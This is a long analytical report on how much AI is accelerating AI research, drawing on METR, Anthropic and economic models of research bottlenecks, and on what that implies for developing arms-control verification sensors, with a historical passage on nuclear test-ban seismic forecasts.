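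The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounds this to "around twice" the old rate and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that some members of the team disagreed with one another.

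The confidence interval covers only statistical noise under one analysis method. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. The timing of the baseline may also affect the estimate. Epoch AI found that the industry's best score had already begun rising about 90% faster in April 2024, so a baseline that starts that spring includes most of the industry's earlier speed-up.

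METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a research speed-up from AI of about 1.7, the same figure that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The figure surprised them; less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. With the same 80% share, the speed-up would be 1.08 under METR's lowest estimate, 1.3 under its all-developer estimate and 2.5 under its highest.

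The 80% share is the weakest of these numbers. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but other explanations remain. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress in OpenAI's models sped up by about the same factor in 2024, when AI was not yet good enough to do much AI research. The usual explanation for that earlier jump is that OpenAI had learned to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's jump in late 2025 could have come from the same advance, a year later. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main cause now.

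The next year of scores should help distinguish these explanations. If Anthropic has simply adopted a better training method, its scores should keep rising at the new, steady rate. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the rate itself should keep rising, unless some other shortage limits it.

Outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for preferring the second explanation, because Anthropic redacted them. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR acknowledges that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, and that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. An arms inspectorate that could publish its conclusions but not its measurements would have the same trouble convincing a rival government.

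Without METR's visit, the public would have had a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that the gain in research speed from AI was significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under double and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

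### From faster progress to research effort

If METR is right, a speed-up of 1.7 or 2 means that AI must contribute considerably more research than Anthropic's human staff. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

AI progress comes from both larger computers and better software, and AI researchers mainly speed up the software. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and that software improves by a factor of about nine, counting training methods and later refinements together. In powers of ten, these rates are 0.65 and 0.95 a year, or 1.61 in total. Doubling the overall pace means reaching 3.21 a year. If computers still contribute 0.65, software has to contribute 2.56, which is 2.7 times its old rate. Cotra estimates that software would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

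Better software in turn requires both labour and computing power to test ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

P = L^½ × C^½

where P is the rate of software progress, L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments. If C stays on its old path, raising P by a factor of 2.7 means raising L by 2.7², or about seven. Repeating the calculation for other speed-ups gives the following results.

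| Overall speed-up from AI | Required rise in the rate of software progress | Required rise in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 2 times | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| 3 times | 4.4 times | 19 times |

METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration factor of 1.3 or 3. If AI caused all of the acceleration, that range would correspond to between about 2 and 19 times the old amount of research labour. The equal weighting, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5, is also a guess. With an exponent of 0.7, doubling overall progress would take four times the labour instead of seven.

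Cotra adds that the required labour grows over time, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. She estimates that it is now about ten times the old amount. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, that AI multiplies their work by about 12, though people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

Other evidence from programming is consistent with a large gain but cannot confirm a tenfold one. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Controlled trials would be better evidence, but METR found by February 2026 that they no longer worked well. Many developers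 declined to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI, and they were probably the ones who gained most from it. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

Cotra's argument also shows a problem with measuring AI effort as a number of human researchers. She uses a tenfold gain to mean that each researcher does ten days of work in a day. This is worth more than hiring nine colleagues, who would have to be briefed and coordinated. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched the gain by hiring any number of people. If she is right, there may be no number of humans that could match the AI's contribution, and a forecaster should say whether "ten times the effort" means ten times the staff or the same staff working ten times as fast.

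Davidson also concludes that if more labour has already doubled the pace of progress, a shortage of computing power for experiments cannot be as severe a limit as some economists thought. The shortage could still become that severe later, and part of the recent gain may have come from AI progress becoming easier for reasons unrelated to effort.

### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic also publishes its own measure of how much research AI does, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it entirely by itself.

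To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). The company sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate copy of Claude graded the results on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

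Claude both gathered the evidence and graded it. Using a separate copy for grading keeps the grader from approving its own notes, but both copies could share a tendency to overrate what AI contributes. The index also relies on written records. A researcher who decides during a walk to abandon a line of research may leave one short message, while an AI agent that runs tests all night leaves thousands of lines.

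Even if the 26% is accurate, it does not directly show how much faster research gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, a gain of only 1.35 times. To reach the sevenfold gain in labour from the calculation above, people would need to be much faster at the work they share with AI. For example, if AI made 90% of the work 20 times faster and left the other 10% unchanged, the total gain would be 6.9 times.

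Either AI saves much more time on shared work than the word "collaborates" suggests, or the untouched part of the job is well below 10%, or the sevenfold figure is too high. The index is more useful for tracking change over time, if Anthropic keeps the same tasks and grader. If a newer Claude graded next year's work more generously, the index would rise even if people worked the same way.

### How long a task AI can finish

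METR's time horizons measure what AI models can do rather than how much they are used. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

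A model that succeeds at tasks half the time is more useful for research whose results can be checked quickly. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks at the limit of the model's horizon, so that it has a 50% chance of completing each one correctly. If nobody can check the results until the end, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If a computer can check each result immediately, the model can retry after each failure and needs about 20 attempts in total, assuming one failure does not make the next more likely. Software for analysing satellite images is closer to the second case, because developers can test it on sites whose contents they already know.

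METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. The models did worse on work that called for judgment. They designed new tests of AI ability for METR, and its staff found none of them useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that led its capability index, on its own real work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

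In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but beyond that point difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fits one straight line through all the data would miss this difference.

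METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the reported horizon were ten hours, the true figure could be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

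AI systems may have shorter horizons on work inside companies than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares what OpenAI and Google have published about tasks their own staff give to AI with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons are not METR's direct measurements, and part of the gap may reflect which tasks employees choose to hand over. Even so, these results give forecasters reason not to assume that an AI system with a ten-hour horizon can take over ten hours of an engineer's ordinary work.

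### Counting published science

Publication counts cover research well outside AI companies, including the fields that produce sensors and materials. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied about two million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. They used the wording of abstracts to identify authors who had begun writing with AI, then compared those authors' output with that of similar scientists. AI users posted about a third more papers in the archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, and over 50% more in the archives for biology and social science.

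They also found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among papers written with AI. Some of the extra output therefore seems to consist of weak papers with polished prose.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at 41 million natural science papers published since 1980. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. The study suggests that AI draws researchers towards questions that already have plenty of data. That would matter for verification, where a useful new sensor may depend on an effect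 that few people have measured.

The threefold difference does not mean that AI made scientists three times faster, because ambitious scientists with large grants may be more likely to adopt AI and would have published more anyway. In addition, for most of the period "AI" meant statistical tools for analysing data, which are very different from the agents of 2026. Kusumegi and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of AI because they follow the same authors before and after adoption, but their data end before capable agents appeared.

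Even when AI causes an increase in papers, it may not mean more discovery. Suppose a laboratory used to write up six of every ten experiments because writing took so long, and with AI it writes up eight. Its published output rises by a third, about as much as Kusumegi and colleagues found among the physicists and computer scientists, but it has run no more experiments. The extra two results may still be worth having, since they could save another laboratory from repeating a failure. But they are probably less interesting than the other six, since the laboratory had previously chosen not to write them up.

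Paper counts can also understate how much research is being done. AI companies do not publish many of their best methods, so faster research at Anthropic might never show up in journals. Military laboratories are even more secretive, and they do much of the research on finding and hiding weapons. A forecaster who sees no acceleration in published work on neutron detectors therefore cannot conclude that the research itself is not accelerating.

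### Sensors and materials

METR's speed-up is the closest of these numbers to what a forecaster wants, but it describes research that is unusually easy for AI to accelerate. The experiments run on computers, many results have a score that a machine can check, and the researchers are expert users of the tool. Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to use its AI capacity to improve AI. A national laboratory working on warhead inspection would have to pay for that capacity and might be unable to use outside models on secret data.

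MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive. Two hypothetical projects illustrate how large the difference could be. Each would take four years without AI, which makes the thinking, programming and analysis seven times faster.

The launcher software needs three years of programming and analysis and one year of collecting images. With AI, the programming and analysis take about five months, so the whole project takes 1.4 years and is 2.8 times faster. A new neutron detector needs one year of design and analysis and three years of growing crystals, building prototypes and testing them. With AI, the project takes 3.1 years, a speed-up of less than 1.3 times. It would still take three years if the design and analysis took no time at all.

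The detector project could speed up more if AI also reduced the amount of physical testing. If better simulations let engineers skip a third of it, the project would take 2.1 years, a speed-up of almost 1.9. Detector builders can judge whether that is realistic much better than an AI company can, so a forecaster should ask them how much of their time they spend on physical tests and how many of those tests simulations could replace.

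## From research effort to technology that inspectors can use

If AI multiplies the research effort behind a new radiation sensor by 20, the sensor will not arrive 20 times sooner. Some of the extra researchers will repeat one another's work, and they will use up the easy ideas faster. Engineers will still have to test prototypes outdoors through a winter, factories will have to make the sensor, and a rival government will have to let inspectors bring it onto a military base.

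### Ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split technological progress into two parts:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the percentage improvement that each researcher produces in a year. If it stayed constant, a field with a fixed number of researchers could improve by the same percentage every year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that it fell in almost every case studied. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

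In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity for chips falls 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, so technology now improves at a little over half its 1930s rate.

These figures describe percentage growth, which is a demanding standard. Research productivity matters less for a treaty that requires one tenfold improvement in a sensor than for one whose sensors must keep improving as violators get better at hiding.

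*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a fuller version of the equation. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's numbers, it is

g = c × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

where g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the level technology has already reached and c is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 allows for duplicated work, and dividing by A^2.4 allows for the loss of easy ideas.

A 20-fold jump in effort therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 20^0.75, or about 9.5. If effort then grows at its usual 4% a year, the pace falls to 4.3 times the old rate after five years and three times after ten, as the easy ideas run out. The decade brings about 49 years of progress at the old rate, compared with the 200 years obtained by multiplying 10 years by 20.

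### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could overcome these diminishing returns by greatly increasing the amount of research effort. They define a century of progress as 100 years of growth at 1.25% a year, roughly the rate their equation gives when research effort grows by 4% a year. Making progress ten times faster requires 21.5 times as much effort at the start, and sustaining that pace requires effort to grow by 40% a year. Over ten years, effort must increase by a factor of 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 620.

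In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, which is a ten-million-fold increase in a decade. Under the equation, this increase produces more than 300 years of progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the equation treats research as pure thought. Experiments also need equipment and manual work, and some must be done in sequence, so they expect smaller gains in experimental fields. They reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computing could produce a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. They add that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and plan the rest far more carefully. To allow for the remaining delays, they raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the increase in their conservative scenario.

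The reply about averages is little comfort to a negotiator who needs one particular detector, though better-planned experiments could help there.

More damagingly, MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that their case "no longer seems clear" if extra researchers add to progress logarithmically, so that each tenfold increase in their number adds the same amount. On that assumption, a ten-million-fold rise in effort makes progress only 13 times faster, even before easy ideas run out. The historical record cannot show which assumption is right, because US research effort has risen only 23-fold since the 1930s and the assumptions differ most at much larger increases.

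### A sensor programme with a fixed part

Economists who expect slower change mostly point to bottlenecks, the parts of a job that AI does not speed up. In a ten-year programme to develop a sensor, for example, field tests and certification might take three years. If AI made the other seven years of work ten times faster, that work would take 0.7 years and the whole programme 3.7. Even if AI did that work instantly, the programme would still take three years.

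MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation implies that a tenfold speed-up needs about 21.5 times the research effort. That much effort would deliver this sensor only 2.7 times as fast. An infinite speed-up would save another 0.7 years, while cutting the tests by a third would save a year.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a general version of this argument. AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. That limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, with zero meaning that it can't at all.

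The table applies his equation to a laboratory with a fixed budget in which AI can take over 70% of the work.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as productive | Speed-up if AI is infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.25 | 3.1 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 3.7 times | 11 times |

The top row matches the sensor programme. The values in the other rows are higher because the laboratory can spend its savings on the remaining work, for example by testing at six sites at once. If the sensor has to survive three winters, extra money cannot shorten the work, so the top row applies.

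*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured bottlenecks in software by following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. With the full set of tools, including autonomous agents, developers recorded 180% more code changes. They worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, because people still had to review the code and decide what to release. On four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but their total use in the first three months did not rise.

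Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, the middle row of the table, but warn that their numbers may not apply to other fields. A sensor needs more physical work than an app, which suggests a tighter bottleneck. But a national laboratory with a contract has a stronger reason to finish its projects than someone with a public code project.

Academic papers show a similar gap between activity and results. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that the number of preprints grew, but they did not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before.

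In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect bottlenecks to delay the largest economy-wide gains by decades. In their model, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. They call their results preliminary, and they built their record of which tasks machines took over by querying ChatGPT.

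*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks. For a single sensor, a forecaster can narrow the disagreement by listing the steps and asking which ones AI could shorten.

### Improvements within an agent's reach

Even the part of research that AI can do may not grow in line with the number of AI researchers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches. People pick more slowly and can reach the whole tree. The share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

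U = h × e^(−a−b) + (1 − h) × e^(−b)

where h is the share within the agents' reach, a measures the agents' search effort and b measures the human effort. More agents raise a, which shrinks only the first term.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the possible improvements to a sensor's signal-processing software, and one large run finds 90% of those, leaving 64% of all possible improvements unfound. A human team that finds a tenth of what remains each year would need 4.2 years to get as far. A second run of the same size finds 90% of the reachable improvements that the first missed, which matches about half a year of human work, and a third matches three weeks.

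If a better model then reaches 60% of the improvements, its first run is worth another 3.4 years. Progress by agents alone would come in jumps, one for each new model, and running the old one again would add little. This weakens the calculation that 25 times as many AI researchers each year means 25 times the research effort, since the extra copies may all search the same branches.

Evidence from early 2026 fits this picture. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model's training over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by around 11%. In a public contest to train such a model quickly, AI contributions brought gains of about 1% each, while one human invention had brought 21%. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that what an agent can add to well-studied software is equivalent to about a week of professional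 work, and in another about a month, so the size of the jump is very uncertain.

AI has also begun to help with harder problems since then. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that by August 2026 AI had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Stephen Smale had listed in 1998 among problems for the next century. Yet the same review found no clear acceleration in seven long-running series of improvements to algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. Unpublished gains inside AI companies would not show up in these series.

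Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out several effects that would smooth or enlarge the jumps. For example, agents also help people work faster, and each human discovery may bring new improvements within the agents' reach. A forecaster using the model should pay more attention to how often better AI models appear than to how many copies run.

### Designs and working devices

*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) divides research into four stages: choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a way to test it, and testing. Any stage can hold back the rest. AI has made some of its clearest gains in design, and people can easily mistake a good design for a finished device.

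In 2025 the physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published computer-generated layouts for gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers to measure tiny distortions of space. In simulations, some of the layouts outperformed the best plans for the next generation of detectors. They could let astronomers survey up to 50 times as much of the universe. The computer search included arrangements of mirrors and lasers that people had never tried.

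Building such an instrument can take much longer than designing it. Rainer Weiss set out the basic design for the American detector LIGO in 1972, construction began in 1994, and LIGO first detected a gravitational wave in 2015. Even if a computer had produced Weiss's design in an afternoon, the project would still have taken most of those 43 years. A smaller instrument, such as a portable radiation detector, would take much less time, but its builders would still have to test whether it survives rain, vibration and careless handling.

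Biology offers a similar contrast. Laboratories had worked out about 170,000 protein structures in 50 years when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold made it possible to predict more than 200 million. Iyer notes in *Does AI speed up research?* that AlphaFold made it much easier to choose which proteins were worth making, but did not really change how a laboratory makes them. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a more recent case, in which an AI system called Robin did in hours the reading and analysis that usually take a team weeks or months. Robin identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness, but doctors cannot prescribe it until trials show that it works.

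Automated laboratories could shorten the experiments themselves. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders chosen by software, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials, partly because its software had analysed the X-ray measurements incorrectly. The robots had sped up the mixing and heating, but checking the products was now the weak point.

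Manufacturing adds its own delay, and inspectorates buy too little to benefit much from mass production. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that solar power's price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while capacity grew more than 100,000-fold. The price therefore fell about 27% with each doubling of capacity. If sensors followed the same curve, expanding a monitoring network from ten sensors to 80 would take three doublings and cut the price per sensor by 62%. A sensor that shares its parts with medical scanners or phones could become cheap much sooner.

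### Why inspectorates adopt equipment slowly

Like most new technology, verification equipment needs a willing buyer. It also needs the consent of the state under inspection, which may want the equipment to fail.

The inspecting side must authenticate the equipment, which means confirming that it measures correctly and that the host has not tampered with it. The host must certify the equipment, which means confirming that it is safe and will not reveal secrets. These checks conflict because a host with enough time to examine every component also has enough time to alter one. To reduce this risk, the two sides can build several identical copies, choose one at random to use and take others apart, but they have to agree on the design first.

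Simpler equipment makes both checks easier. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a prototype device for measuring warheads. It used a 1970s processor because nobody designing that chip could have planned to sabotage a nuclear inspection decades later. AI may make equipment more complex. A neural network might classify radiation readings more accurately than a fixed rule, but neither side could easily show the other how the network would treat every possible reading.

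International agencies also set their own requirements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, needs equipment that resists tampering and works unattended for long periods. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect sound waves and radioactive material from nuclear tests, and it has to certify each station. The delay between research and use has varied considerably at these agencies.

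| Method | Starting point | Use by inspectors or analysts | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA swipe samples that reveal traces of nuclear material | Field trials from 1993 | Routine from 1996 | 3 years |
| CTBTO machine-learning software that matches seismic signals to events | Development from 2009 | Alongside the older software from 2018 | 9 years |
| CTBTO detectors for radioactive xenon | Joint tests from 1999 | First certified system in 2010 | 11 years |
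| Sealed-container checks for weapons plutonium (United States, Russia and IAEA) | Joint work from 1996 | None; the work ended in 2002 | Never adopted |

The lags are only roughly comparable because they are measured from different starting points. Swipe sampling came into use quickly because laboratories already knew how to analyse the samples, and because the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 had embarrassed the inspectors and the governments behind them. The plutonium checks had working prototypes that showed a yes or no while hiding the measurement, but the three parties never agreed to use them.

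Countries can take a long time to trust even ordinary technology for verification, as they did with digital photography. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty let its members photograph one another's territory from aircraft and examine one another's cameras beforehand. Members certified their first digital cameras about 20 years later, after most photographers had given up film. In September 2018 the United States refused to certify the digital equipment on a new Russian aircraft, but it reversed its decision later that month.

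In the sensor programme, the prototype takes seven years, and the deployment lag begins with the three years of tests and certification. If manufacturing and negotiations over the sensor's use add four more years, the whole process takes 14 years without AI and 7.7 years with AI that speeds up the prototype stage tenfold. In this example, twenty times the research effort brings the sensor into use less than twice as fast.

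AI could shorten parts of the lag, especially the search for flaws in software. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed nine security flaws in 2025 and 36 in roughly the first half of 2026, according to *How much has discovery accelerated?*. At least 15 of the 36 showed some sign of AI involvement. Engineers could use the same kind of AI tools to check a sensor before either side accepts it. But they could also find flaws in equipment that both sides accepted years ago, and would then have to certify it again.

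A violator can use a new way of hiding without anyone's approval. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that bottlenecks may slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks, because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. An inspectorate needs its sensor, data link and legal right to visit all at once, so a violator may need to defeat only one of them.

### Ranking technologies by what limits them

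A forecaster can rank technologies by estimating how long each stage would take without AI, dividing each estimate by a plausible speed-up for that stage, and adding up the results. The table uses invented stage lengths and assumed speed-ups of ten times for analysis, five times for design and 1.5 times for experiments, with no speed-up for political acceptance.

| Technology | Analysis, design, experiment, acceptance (years without AI) | Main limit without AI | Total without AI | Total with AI |
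|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that searches satellite images, for one state's own analysts | 4, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | Analysis | 6 years | 1.4 years |
| Sensor with a new optical layout | 1, 4, 2, 1 | Design | 8 years | 3.2 years |
| Neutron detector made from a new crystal | 1, 1, 5, 2 | Experiment | 9 years | 5.6 years |
| Device for measuring warheads on a rival's base | 1, 1, 2, 8 | Political acceptance | 12 years | 9.6 years |

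Technologies that mainly need analysis come first, followed by those that mainly need design, experiments and political acceptance. The main limit can change as AI improves. For the optical sensor, design takes half the time without AI, but experiments take longest with AI, so improving design tools further would save little time.

Forecasters should check the assumed speed-ups against each field's record. Progress on the chess engine Stockfish has not visibly sped up, even though its results are easy to measure and its developers need no laboratory. If a field has had access to capable AI for a year and is still improving at its old rate, forecasters should lower the speed-up they assume for it before moving its technologies up the list.

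How soon a technology can be used can depend as much on the intended user as on the technology. A single state's analysts can start using the image-search software as soon as they trust it. If treaty parties had to accept its output as grounds for an inspection, and took six years to agree, the total with AI would rise from 1.4 to 6.9 years, and the software would drop from first place to third, behind the crystal detector.

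## Forecasting detection and concealment for nuclear agreements

The nuclear test ban is one of the few cases where people can check old forecasts about verification against what happened. Between 1958 and 1963, scientists told American, Soviet and British leaders how small an underground nuclear explosion a seismic network could detect. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, which showed how accurate those estimates had been.

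### The Geneva estimates

Underground explosions and earthquakes both shake the ground, so a network has to identify the cause of a signal as well as detect it and locate its source. Physics Today notes that when experts from East and West met in Geneva in July 1958, they had measurements from only one underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons (kt), equal to 1,700 tonnes of TNT.

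According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet delegation initially wanted 100 to 110 monitoring posts, while two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of 1 kt or more would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British design with 160 to 170 posts on land, which was supposed to identify 90% of events of 5 kt or more. The experts' report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like 5 kt explosions, so inspectors would have to visit those sites.

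New American tests that autumn made the outlook seem much worse. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that officials heard that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. In January 1959 the United States told the Soviet Union that the planned network would work only for explosions of about 20 kt or more. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then testified that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was about zero.

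Romney's estimate depended on three quantities, and he was too pessimistic about each. He thought about 20,000 earthquakes a year reached magnitude 4, when the figure is about 7,500. He expected a dense network to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, when even a sparser one can reach 3 to 3.5. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in the size of the waves. He also seems to have converted magnitude into yield with the formula

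m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

where m is magnitude, Y is yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. This makes magnitude 4.75 equivalent to about 19 kt. At the main Soviet test site, later measurements gave m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, so the same magnitude meant only 2.5 kt.

Also in 1959, the physicist Albert Latter argued that a violator could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which might weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A US panel on seismic research thought a factor of ten more likely, though it knew its estimates rested on very few tests (U.S. State Department, *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*). The largest reduction on record is a factor of 70 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*), and the US National Academies expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. Latter was right that a cavity muffles a test,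 but he overestimated by how much. He also said little about how hard the work would be. By 1965 the United States had spent more than $3.2 million on a cavity for its own experiment but had not started to build it.

| Forecast | What happened | Direction of error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958: the Geneva network would be reliable down to 5 kt | It would probably have been far more sensitive | Too pessimistic | Data from one explosion |
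| 1959: 100 to 500 Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year would look like 5 kt tests | About zero | Too pessimistic | Three errors in the same direction |
| 1959: muffling could weaken signals 300-fold | 70-fold at most so far | Too pessimistic about detection | Theory with little experiment |
| 1958: the first movement of the ground would identify explosions | Background noise often hid it | Too optimistic | Real signals start less clearly |
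| 1962: a state's own sensors would be enough (Soviet position) | Nearly true of larger tests by the late 1960s | Too optimistic at the time | The identification method was still new |

The table does not show that detection generally beats expectations. The experts chose a poor method for distinguishing explosions from earthquakes, and a better one arrived too late for the negotiations. In the early 1960s, seismologists noticed that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions do, relative to the waves each sends through the Earth's interior. By comparing the two kinds of wave and ruling out events that were too deep or too far out at sea, they could identify almost every event above magnitude 4.5.

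More funding helped seismologists improve monitoring. US support for basic seismology rose 26-fold, from about $0.7 million a year to roughly the $18 million that the 1959 panel had recommended. Within a decade, monitoring reached the standard that the US government had wanted in 1963. This is an encouraging precedent for using AI to greatly increase research effort, but the seismologists also gained about 125 new standard stations and hundreds of explosions to study. Extra analysts could not have made the same progress with only the Rainier records.

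### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the United States had cut its demand from 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory to between eight and ten, and then to seven. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. Richards and Zavales report the same numbers, seven and three, in a parallel dispute over unmanned seismic stations.

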